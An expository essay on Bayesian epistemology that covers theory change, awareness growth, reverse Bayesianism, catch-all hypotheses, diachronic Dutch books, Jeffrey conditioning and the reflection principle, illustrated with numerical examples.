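Earman held that when scientists meet a new theory that nobody had allowed for, they redistribute their credences for reasons, but no formal rule determines how. They discuss whether the theory is plausible, and they can do this well or badly.

Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, argued that statistical inference can shed light on theory change. He proposed using Bayes' theorem to compute the probabilities of rival paradigms, with priors that reflect, among other things, a preference for simple theories. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) objects that such priors are hard or impossible to construct in practice, and that the proposal involves "a truly remarkable form of Platonism". A scientist can reach a positive credence in a paradigm by Bayes' theorem only if she always had one, even before she had seen the paradigm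 stated.

Williamson and Earman disagree less than they seem to. Suppose the colleague who is splitting "jade" knows that dealers in his town sell far more nephrite than jadeite. Earman would call that a reason to give nephrite more than half of the 0.6. Williamson can include it in K, and his method will take it into account. They disagree about cases where such reasons don't settle the split. Williamson's method still produces one exact answer, while on Earman's view several answers may be equally reasonable. The jade example favours Earman here, because when K doesn't settle the split, Williamson's answer depends on how many words there are for jade.

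Yet if no rule governs these changes, they may seem to be irrational. A change of credence that doesn't come from conditionalizing is a non-Bayesian shift, and there is a well-known argument that anyone who plans one can lose money for certain. The appraiser with the green stone had a credence of 0.5 that the knife would leave no mark, and of 0.8 in jade if it left none. Suppose that she planned to move to 0.9 instead, and that a bookmaker knew it. The bets would go like this:

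- Before the test, he buys from her for 80 cents a bet that pays $1 if the stone is jade. They agree to cancel it if the knife leaves a mark.
- He also sells her, for 5 cents, a bet that pays 10 cents if the knife leaves no mark.
- If there is no mark, he sells her the jade bet back for 90 cents.

If there is no mark, she loses 10 cents on the jade bet and makes 5 on the other. If there is a mark, she loses only the 5 cents she paid. She is 5 cents down either way, although each price looked fair to her when she accepted it.

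The bookmaker needs to know in advance how the agent will depart from conditionalization. A physicist who is surprised by a new theory had no plan for responding to it, so nobody could have set up the bets. Geoffrey Hellman examined these betting arguments together with non-Bayesian shifts and concluded that Bayesian analysis is incomplete but not incorrect. That seems right about conditionalization, but it doesn't settle whether some further rule could complete the analysis.

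### Changing hypotheses in the middle of an inquiry

*Theory change and Bayesian statistical inference* (Romeijn, 2005) proposed such a rule for statistics and illustrated it with a vet testing cows during an epidemic. A farmer says he has treated his herd with a drug, and the vet gives this a credence of 0.5. Treated cows catch the disease at a rate of 0.2 and untreated cows at a rate of 0.4. The first five cows test positive. Each result halves the odds that the herd was treated, so her credence drops to 0.03.

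Five positives in a row would be odd even for an untreated herd, so she looks into the drug and finds that it is an unstable vaccine. Careful use lowers the rate to 0.025, but careless use makes 0.9 of the cows ill, or at least makes them appear ill. She splits "treated" into "treated carefully" and "treated carelessly".

This differs from dividing jade into jadeite and nephrite. In her model, "treated" was the set of endless series of test results in which the fraction of positives is 0.2. A series with a fraction of 0.9 was never in that set, so her new hypotheses are not parts of the old one. Romeijn proposes that she keep the distance between old and new hypotheses as small as possible. She assumes that one farmer in five is careless, which keeps the average rate among treated herds at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.2. Then she divides the 0.03 in the same proportion, giving 0.006 to careless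 treatment and 0.024 to careful treatment.

Ten more positive tests raise her probability for careless treatment to 0.95 and her probability that the next cow will test positive to 0.88. Under her original two hypotheses, her probability for a positive test could never have exceeded 0.4.

The example also shows a drawback of conservativity. Suppose she had known about the vaccine from the start, with the same assumption about careless farmers. Her priors would have been 0.5 for no treatment, 0.4 for careful treatment and 0.1 for careless treatment. Five positives have a probability of about 0.59 if the treatment was careless and 0.01 if there was none. Her credence in careless treatment after five tests would then have been 0.92, and it is 0.006 only because she thought of the possibility late. Her 0.03 was low because the tests fitted the old idea of treatment badly. When she carries that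 number over to the new hypotheses, she counts the tests against careless treatment, even though it is the only hypothesis that explains them.

Williamson's method would have the same effect if she used it here, because it uses the old credences but not the evidence behind them. To do better, she has to keep her records and work out what the old results would have meant in the new terms. Wenmackers and Romeijn move in this direction with a second update rule for new theories. It preserves the ratios among the old hypotheses and lets evidence she already has confirm the new one.

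Rules that preserve ratios can constrain an agent too little. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) studies a rule that lets the ratio of an agent's credences in two events change only if the evidence contradicts some of the possibilities in at least one of them. Suppose the vet had never thought about the test kits, and now discovers that some are faulty and that hers came from the bad batch. Every event she had a credence in, such as "the herd was treated and the next cow tests positive", includes possibilities in which her kit was sound. The evidence contradicts those possibilities, so the rule doesn't require her to keep any of her old ratios and leaves her almost entirely free to choose new ones.

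## What should a Bayesian do about possibilities never thought of before?

The vet had never considered that her test kits might be faulty, so her discovery that they were is a case of awareness growth. Awareness growth is common, and the standard Bayesian rule gives little guidance on how to respond to it.

Suppose someone has received a book and hasn't unwrapped it. She gives 0.6 to X, that it is a novel, and 0.4 to Y, that it is a collection of poems. She has never heard of short stories. Then a friend mentions them, and she has a third possibility to consider, Z. Conditionalization is silent about Z, because she had no old credence in it. If she simply adds Z to her algebra and leaves her other credences alone, she is stuck:

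Cr(Z) ≤ 1 − Cr(X or Y) = 1 − 1 = 0

That leaves 0 for Z, and, as with Putnam's sequence, conditionalization can't raise a credence from 0. She could never come to believe that the contents page was a list of stories, however much it looked like one. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, points out that a physicist hearing of general relativity for the first time would be in the same position. An ideal Bayesian who had credences in all possible propositions from the start, including theories that nobody has invented yet, would never have this problem, but appealing to such an agent doesn't solve it for those who do.

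### Three ways for awareness to grow

The unwrapped book comes from de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, who uses it to separate three kinds of case.

| Kind of growth | What the recipient notices | Possibilities she then considers |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | The book may be a hardback or a paperback | Hardback novel, paperback novel, hardback poems, paperback poems |
| Internal | Poems may be in prose or in verse | Novel, prose poems, verse poems |
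| Lateral | The book may contain short stories | Novel, poems, short stories |

In orthogonal and internal growth, the new possibilities are parts of old ones, so the person already has some credence to divide among them. Most of the debate has been about lateral growth, in which the new possibility is an alternative to all those the person had in mind. Other writers call the first two kinds refinement and the third expansion.

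### Keeping the old ratios

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that they called reverse Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, state it in general form. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that a person already took seriously, becoming aware of something new should not change the ratio between them:

Cr_new(A) / Cr_new(B) = Cr_old(A) / Cr_old(B)

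Say the recipient decides to give 0.2 to short stories. That leaves 0.8 for the old possibilities, which she divides as before:

- Novel: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- Poems: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- Short stories: 0.2

If she later learns that the book doesn't contain short stories, she conditionalizes and returns to 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 for a novel. So the rule amounts to conditionalization in reverse. Like conditionalization, it is conservative, but it doesn't supply the 0.2, which she has to find in some other way.

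### Two tenants and two tails

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2021) gives a simple case in which the rule goes wrong. You are staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give probability 0.5 to its being the landlord and 0.5 to its being Bob. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so you also give 0.5 to the proposition that a tenant is singing. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

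1. Before this thought, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had the same credence.
2. If all the old ratios stay the same, these two must still have equal credences.
3. But a tenant is now singing if Bob is or if the other tenant is, so your credence in "a tenant is singing" is the sum of your credences in those two.
4. Therefore the other tenant gets 0.

The rule was supposed to make room for new possibilities, but it gives this one a probability of zero. Applying it only to incompatible propositions, as in the version above, doesn't help. The landlord is incompatible with "a tenant", so both stay at 0.5. The landlord is also incompatible with "Bob", so "Bob" has to be 0.5 as well, which still leaves zero for the other tenant.

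Mahtani then tries a narrower rule that Steele and Stefánsson suggested, on which a ratio must stay the same only if the new possibility is evidentially irrelevant to the pair. It is irrelevant if it is incompatible with both of them, or if supposing it true would leave their ratio unchanged. The other tenant is incompatible with both Bob and the landlord, so those two remain equally probable. He is not irrelevant to "landlord" versus "tenant", so that ratio may change. You can therefore assign 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to the other tenant, which seems reasonable.

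But the narrower rule fails in the example of a fair ten-pence coin toss. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads, tails and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you realise that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Stonehenge is incompatible with both heads and the lion, so the narrower rule keeps those two equally probable. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, they get 0.4 each, which gives tails a probability of 0.6 even though you know the coin is fair. You should have taken the 0.2 from the lion alone, leaving heads at 0.5.

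| Flat / coin | Before | Sensible credences in the flat | Sensible credences for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord / heads | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Bob / lion | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Other tenant / Stonehenge | none | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Any tenant / tails | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The old credences and the logical relations are the same in both cases, but the right answers differ. So no rule based only on those credences and relations can get both right.

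Mahtani thinks the missing information lies in attitudes that people have without being conscious of them. If the singer shouts that he is the other tenant, a first-time visitor to what looks like shared accommodation will be mildly surprised, but someone who has stayed many times in what they took to be a cosy flat for two will be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps a credence that each visitor had all along and would have revealed if offered a bet. In that case, a visitor can sometimes conditionalize after all, for example on something odd in the singer's voice. This is plausible for tenants and coins, but Mahtani says in a footnote that it may not hold for radically new concepts, which are the cases that worried Lakatos.

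### When noticing a possibility is itself informative

Steele and Stefánsson object more generally that becoming aware of a new possibility can give a person reasons to favour one old possibility over another, in which case she ought to change the ratio of their probabilities. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your birthday party. This makes an affair seem less likely than it did before, relative to their simply being warm friends.

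Another of their examples shows that the same thing can happen when someone only divides old possibilities. You know that a cinema will show either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, and say that you give 0.5 to each genre. Then it occurs to you that the dialogue might be easy or hard to follow. You regard the cinema's owner as simple-minded, so you give 0.8 to easy dialogue. You associate easy dialogue with thrillers, so you give a thriller 0.7 if the dialogue is easy and 0.3 if it is hard. Your credence in a thriller should now be

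0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

A critic might say that you should have worked this out earlier, since you already knew about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you lacked only one link in the inference, which the new distinction supplied.

A defender of reverse Bayesianism could say that in these cases your awareness first grows, with every ratio unchanged, and then you learn something that changes the ratios. But you make no observation after thinking of the party, so it is hard to say what you learned or why you learned it only after your awareness grew.

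They trace the failure to the way possibilities depend on vocabulary. In their model, a possibility assigns "true" or "false" to each basic proposition the person is aware of. When she adds a basic proposition such as "the dialogue is easy", she replaces every old possibility with longer ones that also assign it a truth value, so her grasp of all the old propositions changes a little. No clear line then separates the credences that the change affects from those it doesn't. They still accept reverse Bayesianism when the new possibility is irrelevant to the old ones being compared, but the person has to judge for herself when it is irrelevant.

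### Matching before counting

In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) tries to defend reverse Bayesianism against Mahtani's cases by separating two stages. In awareness revision, a person works out which propositions she can now distinguish and which of them are the same as her old ones. In belief extension, she assigns credences to these propositions. Reverse Bayesianism applies only at this second stage.

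This could let the same rule give the right answer for both the flat and the coin. Before your awareness grew, you didn't distinguish Bob's singing from a tenant's singing, so you had one possibility with two names. If you match it with the new possibility that Bob is singing, the rule keeps Bob's singing as likely as the landlord's. With the coin, you also had one possibility for tails and the lion. If you match it with the new possibility of tails, the rule keeps heads and tails at 0.5 each, and the lion and Stonehenge share the 0.5 for tails.

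The difficulty now lies entirely in how to match old possibilities with new ones. Roussos leaves open how people choose their matches but proposes that they do so conservatively, preserving any earlier reasoning about the structure of the possibilities that the change hasn't disturbed. This fits the coin well, because you gave 0.5 to tails on the grounds that a fair coin has two sides, and Stonehenge doesn't affect that reason. In the flat, the change does disturb your reasoning, because you were dividing your credence between two people and now there may be three. But someone who matches possibilities in this way is deciding which new proposition an old thought corresponds to. The physicist made the same kind of decision when she chose which of Einstein's quantities to equate with the old "mass", and Williamson's method took that choice as given.

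### Leaving room for "something else"

The recipient of the book had no credence left for other possibilities, because her credences that it was a novel and that it was poems added up to 1. She could have reserved some for a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", like the one in each of Shimony's inquiries. Many philosophers think this doesn't help, because nobody can say how probable "something else" is, or how probable the evidence would be if it were true.

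Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, include a catch-all hypothesis but give it no numerical probability, an approach they call open-minded Bayesianism. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She thinks that a careful kitchen infects 1 per cent of its dishes and a careless one 20 per cent. All five tests are positive. The probability of this result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is careful, and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, if it is careless. If she began with equal credences in the two hypotheses, she now favours carelessness by more than three million to one.

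Suppose the catch-all has an unknown prior τ. The two hypotheses then each have a prior of (1 − τ)/2, and this factor cancels when the agent divides one posterior by the other, so she can compare the hypotheses without knowing how likely it is that both are wrong. Wenmackers and Romeijn call this version vocal because τ remains in her calculations. In the silent version, she leaves out the catch-all and makes every credence conditional on the truth being among the hypotheses she is considering.

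Five positives out of five would be strange even in a careless kitchen, so she wonders whether her test strips were contaminated. In that case every test would be positive. At this point Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend the vocal version. She takes the new hypothesis out of the catch-all, gives it the prior she would have given it at the start, and calculates how the five results bear on it. With equal priors for all three hypotheses, contaminated strips are now 1/0.00032 = 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. If c is her resulting credence in contaminated strips, their second update rule for each old hypothesis H is

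Cr_new(H) = (1 − c) × Cr_old(H)

Here c is about 0.9997, so the inspector's credence in a careless kitchen falls from almost 1 to about 0.0003. The old hypotheses keep their ratio, as reverse Bayesianism requires. But unlike the vet with the unstable vaccine, the inspector doesn't count the old results as evidence against the hypothesis that best explains them.

One drawback is that her credences are only conditional, so she never has an opinion about whether the truth is on her list. A second drawback matters more for meaning. She first described her evidence as "five dishes are infected". Contaminated strips don't make it probable that five dishes are infected, so to get her result she has to redescribe the evidence as "five dishes appear to be infected". Wenmackers and Romeijn say in a footnote that the evidence itself may change with a new hypothesis, but their rule starts from the new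 description, which she has to find herself.

### Was the room there all along?

De Canson thinks the critics have misunderstood catch-alls, and that orthodox Bayesianism needs no amendment. By orthodox Bayesianism she means the two core norms plus the claim that the whole set of possibilities stands for what is necessarily true. An algebra contains the negation of each of its members, so anyone who can consider "the book is a novel or poems" can also consider "the book is something else". That catch-all is in the agent's algebra whether or not the agent's awareness ever grows.

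Whether someone can assign a credence to a catch-all depends on what they know, and some catch-alls are easier to judge than some ordinary hypotheses. If the book is from a friend who loves experimental literature and finds novels and poems banal, "something else" may be the most probable option. A physicist who knows how many theories her predecessors abandoned may be confident that the true theory is one that nobody has yet formulated. Someone with no training in physics, however, may know two rival theories only by name and have no idea how to compare them.

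De Canson concludes that all awareness growth is refinement. Suppose the recipient gives probability 0.48 to a novel, 0.32 to poems and 0.2 to something else. When she hears of short stories, she divides "something else" into short stories and "something else still", perhaps giving them 0.15 and 0.05. She has learned to make a finer distinction without adding to the space of possibilities, just as she would if she found out that some poems are in prose.

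On this simple picture, the recipient in the first example got stuck because she gave no credence to "something else". She might be convinced that every book must be a novel or poems, but De Canson answers that she would then be mistaking a contingent truth for a necessary one. Bayesian theory requires people to recognise every necessary truth. Bayesians have long known that this is too demanding, and awareness growth adds no new problem.

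Steele and Stefánsson, who had seen an early version of the argument, agree that people can have credences in vague propositions like "something else". They doubt that rationality requires everyone to have a credence in a proposition that covers all the remaining possibilities. To understand such a proposition, a person would need some idea of the complete set of possibilities, but by assumption she can't describe some of them.

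Even if de Canson is right that an orthodox Bayesian can represent awareness growth, that leaves open which credences a person should adopt afterwards, a question she treats separately. Conditionalization doesn't require the recipient to divide 0.2 into 0.15 and 0.05. An example in *Unforeseen Evidence* shows that such choices can matter. A patient gives 1/2 to disease A and 1/4 each to B and C. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants and that tests have excluded the second. The patient's old credences don't determine how he should divide C's 1/4 between the variants. If he divides it equally and then conditionalizes, he gets 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. If he puts nearly all of it on the excluded variant, his credence in C falls almost to zero.

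### What the arguments for conditionalization support

Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* applies six of the usual arguments for conditionalization to awareness growth. The arguments form three pairs, each with one argument about practical benefits and one about the accuracy of a person's credences. All six support conditionalization when she is responding to evidence, but they disagree about which credences she should adopt when her awareness grows.

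One pair of arguments compares plans for changing credences by their expected value. To calculate it, a person has to know what she would learn in each possible situation. She can do this for evidence, since she can consider in advance that a test might come out positive. But to consider in advance that she might think of short stories, she must already have thought of them, so she can't calculate the expected value of a plan for responding to new possibilities. The arguments therefore don't rule out any such plan, and Pettigrew calls the resulting norm Anything Goes.

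Another pair of arguments shows that certain plans guarantee a loss of money or of accuracy. These arguments support the Weak Reflection Principle, which says that a person's present credences should be a weighted average of the credences she might later adopt. This principle permits some very odd plans. Suppose you give credence 1/2 to Jan being on the left and 1/2 to her being on the right. You plan to lower your credence in "left" to 5/12 if you learn to distinguish socialists from communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if you learn to distinguish two kinds of conservative. Neither change has any justification, but the principle allows both because they average out at 1/2. It will allow any change if you imagine a suitable plan for the opposite change.

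In the remaining two arguments, a person uses their old credences to judge which new ones are best. When a possibility is divided into finer ones, the old credences come out best, so the person must keep them. Pettigrew calls this norm Conservatism and thinks it is too strong. Suppose you give 1/3 each to Jan's being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, only because you know nothing about her. You then discover that there are two kinds of liberal, classical liberals and ordoliberals. Pettigrew thinks you could reasonably move to 1/4 for each of the four positions, which raises your total for "liberal" to 1/2. If you instead discover a rival possibility, such as Jan's being a leftist, these arguments support nothing stronger than Anything Goes, because your old credences don't cover it.

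The example of the liberals won't convince everyone, because it relies on giving equal probability to each item on a list. Lists are easy to manipulate, as the beginner and the mineralogist showed when they listed the kinds of green stone. Someone who learned a finer classification of conservatives first would have the opposite bias. But Pettigrew needs only the weaker claim that changing from thirds to quarters is permissible, and someone who assigned thirds because they counted three positions has little reason to keep them after counting four.

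He concludes that your old credences constrain your new ones only while they keep their authority for you. They tend to lose it when you realise that you would have started with different priors if you had known about the new possibility. Usually this affects only some of your credences. When you hear that Jan may be a leftist, you may rethink your opinions about her politics, but you have no reason to rethink how many white rhinos are left. Sometimes a change is required. If you give 1/3 each to "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative", you will pay £1 for each of three bets that return £3 if you are right. You break even if Jan holds one of those positions and lose £3 if she is a leftist. Once you are aware of that possibility, you can see that the bets might lose money and can't make any.

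### Working out what the new idea is

All of these theories assume that the agent understands the new possibility when she meets it. Joseph Halpern and Evan Piermont drop this assumption in *Dynamic Awareness* (2020). In their model, an agent can suspect that there are propositions she is unaware of. She represents them by "shadow propositions", placeholders for things she can't yet describe. When she becomes aware of a new proposition, she has to decide which of her placeholders, if any, it corresponds to.

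In the simplest example, an agent has two placeholders, q and q′, and believes that q is true and q′ is false. She then becomes aware of a proposition p. She gives probability α to the possibility that p is what she had vaguely represented as q, and 1 − α to the possibility that it is what she had represented as q′. Her credence in p is therefore α, and it comes entirely from how she interprets p, since she has learned nothing about whether p is true. The model allows any α from 0 to 1. Her earlier credences don't determine α, because she couldn't think about p before and so had no view on which placeholder it matched.

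They apply the idea to hygiene ratings. A restaurant rated B on a scale from A to F has done better than average, so we might expect the owner to display the rating. But the owner may suspect that customers who have never heard of the scheme will assume there are only two grades, pass and fail, and read the B as a fail. In that case it may be wiser not to display it. What customers conclude about the kitchen depends on which scale they think the letter belongs to.

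The model also explains why reverse Bayesianism often fails for people who think about their own ignorance. Suppose you see a colleague do something that looks foolish. Your credence that you have thought of everything relevant is 0.9. If you have, your credence that he is being rational is 0.2, and if you have missed something, it is 0.8. Your overall credence that he is being rational is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Then you become aware of a consideration you had missed, without learning whether it is true. You now know you hadn't thought of everything, so your credence rises to 0.8. That discovery alone has changed the ratio between "rational" and "irrational" from about 1:3 to 4:1.

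### How much of meaning revision is this?

These theories handle two of the four forms of meaning revision fairly well. They were designed for adding a term for something new, and they all allow a person to split an old term, although most leave her to decide how to divide its credence.

These accounts of new possibilities don't describe dropping a term. In Steele and Stefánsson's model, the new stock of basic propositions always includes the old one, and on de Canson's view, each old proposition survives as a combination of finer ones. Wenmackers and Romeijn say the phlogiston theory may become so improbable that no scientist considers it again, but scientists who disbelieve the theory still have the term in their language.

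The problem is hardest when a word stays the same but its meaning changes. Reverse Bayesianism applies only to propositions that stay the same when a person's awareness grows. Some defenders have answered counterexamples by denying that the propositions in them stay the same. On this view, the claim that light always has the same measured speed became a different proposition once physicists had heard of special relativity, so the rule never applied to it. Mahtani warns that if every growth in awareness replaces old propositions with new ones, the rule never applies to anything. Steele and Stefánsson also reject the reply, because they think the physicists had the same proposition throughout and came to understand it differently.

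That seems right for the speed of light, but not for the astronomer who stops counting Pluto as a planet. Her sentence "There are eight planets" expresses a new proposition. Once she has decided what "planet" will mean, she can use Roussos's matching, or a probability like Halpern and Piermont's α, to connect her new classification with her old opinions. Neither gives her a reason to prefer the new meaning. She may have found such a reason by thinking about what astronomers use the word for, without making any new observation.

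## Can it be rational to change one's beliefs by reflection alone?

The astronomer may take Pluto off her list of planets after an afternoon spent thinking about data she has had for months. The standard Bayesian rule gives her no way to change her credences, because she has learned no proposition to conditionalize on.

Yet people often change their minds just by thinking, and are often right to. Someone who is asked whether 8,051 is a prime number may give it a credence of 0.3. If she then notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7², and therefore 83 × 97, her credence should fall to 0, although she has consulted nothing but her own arithmetic. The probability axioms rule out even her initial 0.3, because "8,051 is prime" is false in every possible situation and so should have had a credence of 0 from the start.

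### A loss whatever happens

The best-known argument against changing credences except by conditionalizing uses bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The appraiser lost 5 cents to one when she planned to move to 0.9 after the knife test instead of 0.8. Skyrms (1993) sets out the general argument in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* and credits it to the philosopher David Lewis.

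The same trades work against an agent who has a credence of 0.5 in E and of 0.6 in H given E, but will move to 0.8 in H if she learns E. A bettor buys from her a $1 bet on H, which they cancel if E is false, and sells it back to her if E is true. He also sells her a bet that pays 20 cents if E is true. Her gains and losses are:

| | E is true | E is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on H, sold at 60 and bought back at 80 | −20 cents | 0 |
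| Bet on E, bought at 10 | +10 cents | −10 cents |
| Total | −10 cents | −10 cents |

Her loss equals the size of the departure times her credence in E, here 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If she planned to move to 0.4 instead, the bettor could reverse the trades and win the same amount. An agent who plans to conditionalize isn't exposed to this guaranteed loss. Anything a bettor could win from her by waiting for the evidence, he could also win by betting today, and he can't guarantee a win today because her current credences obey the axioms.

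The philosopher Patrick Maher objects that the agent will see the trap and refuse to bet. Skyrms answers that the bettor can wait. If E turns out to be true, he offers her a bet on H for 80 cents, which she will then think fair. By her present credences that bet will be worth only 60 cents, so she now expects to lose 20 cents if E is true. Since she gives E a probability of 0.5, her expected loss is 10 cents. This loss isn't certain, since H may be true, but by her present estimate she gains nothing by refusing to bet now.

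### What the bets take for granted

The bets work only if the bettor knows the agent's plan in advance, which is why they could not be used against the physicist surprised by a new theory. Skyrms proves that an agent with a rule for every possible observation can avoid them only if the rule is conditionalization, but he notes that this "does not show that one must have an updating rule." The astronomer has no rule that tells her what she will believe after an afternoon's thought, so she has to do the thinking to find out.

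*Diachronic Dutch book arguments* (2012) goes further and rejects all arguments that combine bets made at different times, including the one for conditionalization. The paper argues that the best test for separating that argument from the less plausible ones, as philosophers had hoped to do, misclassifies some cases of reasonable self-doubt.

The argument also assumes that the agent trades the same bet both times. After the knife test, the appraiser gave probabilities of 0.4 to jadeite, 0.4 to nephrite and 0.2 to dyed quartz. Tonight she counts both jadeite and nephrite as jade, so she will buy or sell a bet on "This stone is jade" for 80 cents. Suppose that tomorrow she follows the dealer in using "jade" only for jadeite, and her price drops to 40 cents. A bettor who knows this sells her a bet tonight for 80 cents and buys one with the same wording from her tomorrow for 40.

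If the words kept their meaning, she would lose 40 cents for certain. But each bet pays according to what its words meant when she traded it. She does lose 40 cents if the stone is jadeite, because the payments cancel, or if it is quartz, because neither bet pays. If it is nephrite, however, tonight's bet pays her a dollar and tomorrow's costs her nothing, so she ends up 60 cents ahead. On average she gains

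0.4 × (−40) + 0.4 × 60 + 0.2 × (−40) = 0 cents

Both trades were fair. A Dutch book exposes a fault in someone's credences in propositions, and her credences never changed. So betting arguments can't show that revising a meaning is irrational, or that one revision is better than another. Chalmers relied on much the same fact when he took a rational person's violation of conditionalization as a sign that a word had changed its meaning.

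### Jeffrey: evidence that nobody can put into words

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey had doubts about conditionalization for reasons unrelated to meaning. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he considers the definition of a Bayesian as someone who updates by conditionalizing, and replies that "on that usage I'm no Bayesian". His reason is that people often can't say which proposition they should conditionalize on.

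In one of his examples, you are about to hear a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. You know the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and you give each a probability of about 0.5. After hearing the voice, you give Gielgud 0.9. Something definite about the voice convinced you, but you can't describe it in a sentence, and you might not recognise the right sentence if someone else wrote it down.

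Jeffrey's rule for such cases starts from the new credences in the two actors and works out the rest. With G for Gielgud and O for Olivier,

Cr_new(H) = Cr_new(G) × Cr_old(H | G) + Cr_new(O) × Cr_old(H | O)

Let H be the claim that the reader loved the actress Vivien Leigh. If your credence in H was 0.9 given that the reader was Olivier and 0.1 given that it was Gielgud, then your overall credence in H was 0.5 before the recording and is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 after it. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which you become certain which actor was reading.

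The rule is correct only if hearing the voice left your credences in H given each actor unchanged. Jeffrey did not think such conditional credences always stay the same. He admitted that any change of credence fits the rule if you divide the possibilities finely enough, down to complete descriptions of the situation, but he thought that doing this was "simply to start over from scratch".

Jeffrey called his general view radical probabilism. As Bradley describes it in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, the view rejects both the idea that inquiry has an ideal, unbiased starting point and the idea that only learning something for certain can justify a change of belief. Bayesians who adopt it avoid one of the problems in Howson's argument, which is that an agent whose prior fixes her response to all future experience can't correct a mistake in that prior. A radical probabilist may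 decide that her prior was a bad one and change it.

### The reflection principle

A view this permissive needs limits. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, finds one by looking at an ordinary market. Today an apple costs $1 and an orange $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1 and an apple either $1 or $2. A trader can sell an orange today for $3, to be delivered tomorrow, then buy two apples for $2 and keep the remaining $1. Tomorrow he sells the apples for at least $2 and buys the orange he owes for $1.

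He can't lose, because an orange costs three times as much as an apple today but will cost no more than an apple tomorrow. In general, a trader can make a certain profit exactly when no mixture of tomorrow's possible prices yields today's. Credences are prices for bets, so an agent's credences today must be a mixture of the credences she might have tomorrow, as Pettigrew's Weak Reflection Principle also requires. If she also has credences about what her own credences will be, Skyrms derives a more exact condition:

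Cr_today(H) = sum of a × Cr_today(Cr_tomorrow(H) = a), over every value a

For example, suppose a juror has heard all the evidence and has a credence of 0.7 that the defendant is guilty. She plans to think it over tonight, and expects to end up at 0.9 with probability 2/3 or at 0.3 with probability 1/3. Her present credence meets the condition because it equals the probability-weighted average of her possible later credences, 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. If she were sure of ending up at 0.8 or higher, her present credence would be too low. The condition doesn't specify how she should think tonight, and it allows her credence to change without new evidence.

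The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called this condition the reflection principle. It applies to any change of credence that someone foresees, whether the change comes from thought, evidence or a head injury. The name is misleading here because "reflection" in this sense doesn't mean thinking something over.

Van Fraassen first defended the principle with a Dutch book, but *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995) no longer relies on bets. He imagines a forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain on the evening news. The forecaster's manual gives a rule for revising the figure in the light of overnight data, and whatever the data are, the morning forecast will be below 20 per cent. The evening forecast is clearly poor, even if nobody bets against him. Van Fraassen concludes that a forecaster's present opinion should lie within the range of opinions he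 might come to have.

Ulysses is the obvious counterexample. He gives a probability of perhaps 0.05 to the claim that he can safely steer towards the Sirens, and he knows that once he hears them he will give it 0.95. The principle seems to require him to give it 0.95 now. Spohn (2023) says it is well known that the principle holds only under restrictions. A natural restriction is that people should defer only to later opinions that they expect to reach in a way they trust. This excludes Ulysses, who doesn't trust the song, but not the juror, who trusts a night's thought.

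Even with that restriction, the principle relates credences in the same proposition at two times. An astronomer who foresees that her profession will redefine "planet" next year can expect her credence in "There are eight planets" to jump because the sentence will express a different proposition, not because of any fault in her opinions. If she expects to invent a concept she now lacks, the principle does not apply, since she has no present credence in propositions that involve that concept.

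### Van Fraassen on mechanical rationality

Van Fraassen also thinks that a person can be rational without following any rule for revising her beliefs, but that if she does follow one, it must be Bayesian, as Kvanvig (1994) summarises the position in *A critique of van Fraassen's voluntaristic epistemology*. Van Fraassen compares a policy for changing one's opinions to the rules of chess, which permit certain moves and leave the player to choose among them. The person may respond to new theoretical ideas as well as to observations. But he considers a policy flawed if it is bound to make her rule out some possibility she now leaves open, whatever she experiences. If that possibility were true, she would be certain to go wrong.

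Dormandy (2012), in *Rationality*, describes the view under criticism as one on which rational agents are "mere data crunchers" who take in evidence and produce a new set of credences. Van Fraassen argues that this view leaves no room for a scientist's move to a radically different theory, or for a religious conversion, although such changes can be rational.

Dormandy accepts the criticism of the picture but thinks Bayesians can do without the picture. In her view, conditionalizing on one's total evidence is still the only rational response to evidence, but Bayesian theory leaves open what counts as evidence. She compares the theory to a house with a foundation and frame but no walls or plumbing yet. For her, evidence includes any experience that gives a person a reason for belief, even one that surprises the person and overturns much of what they thought. She also discusses newly grasped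 propositions as evidence. A convert may therefore have conditionalized on something that an observer with a narrower idea of evidence would have missed.

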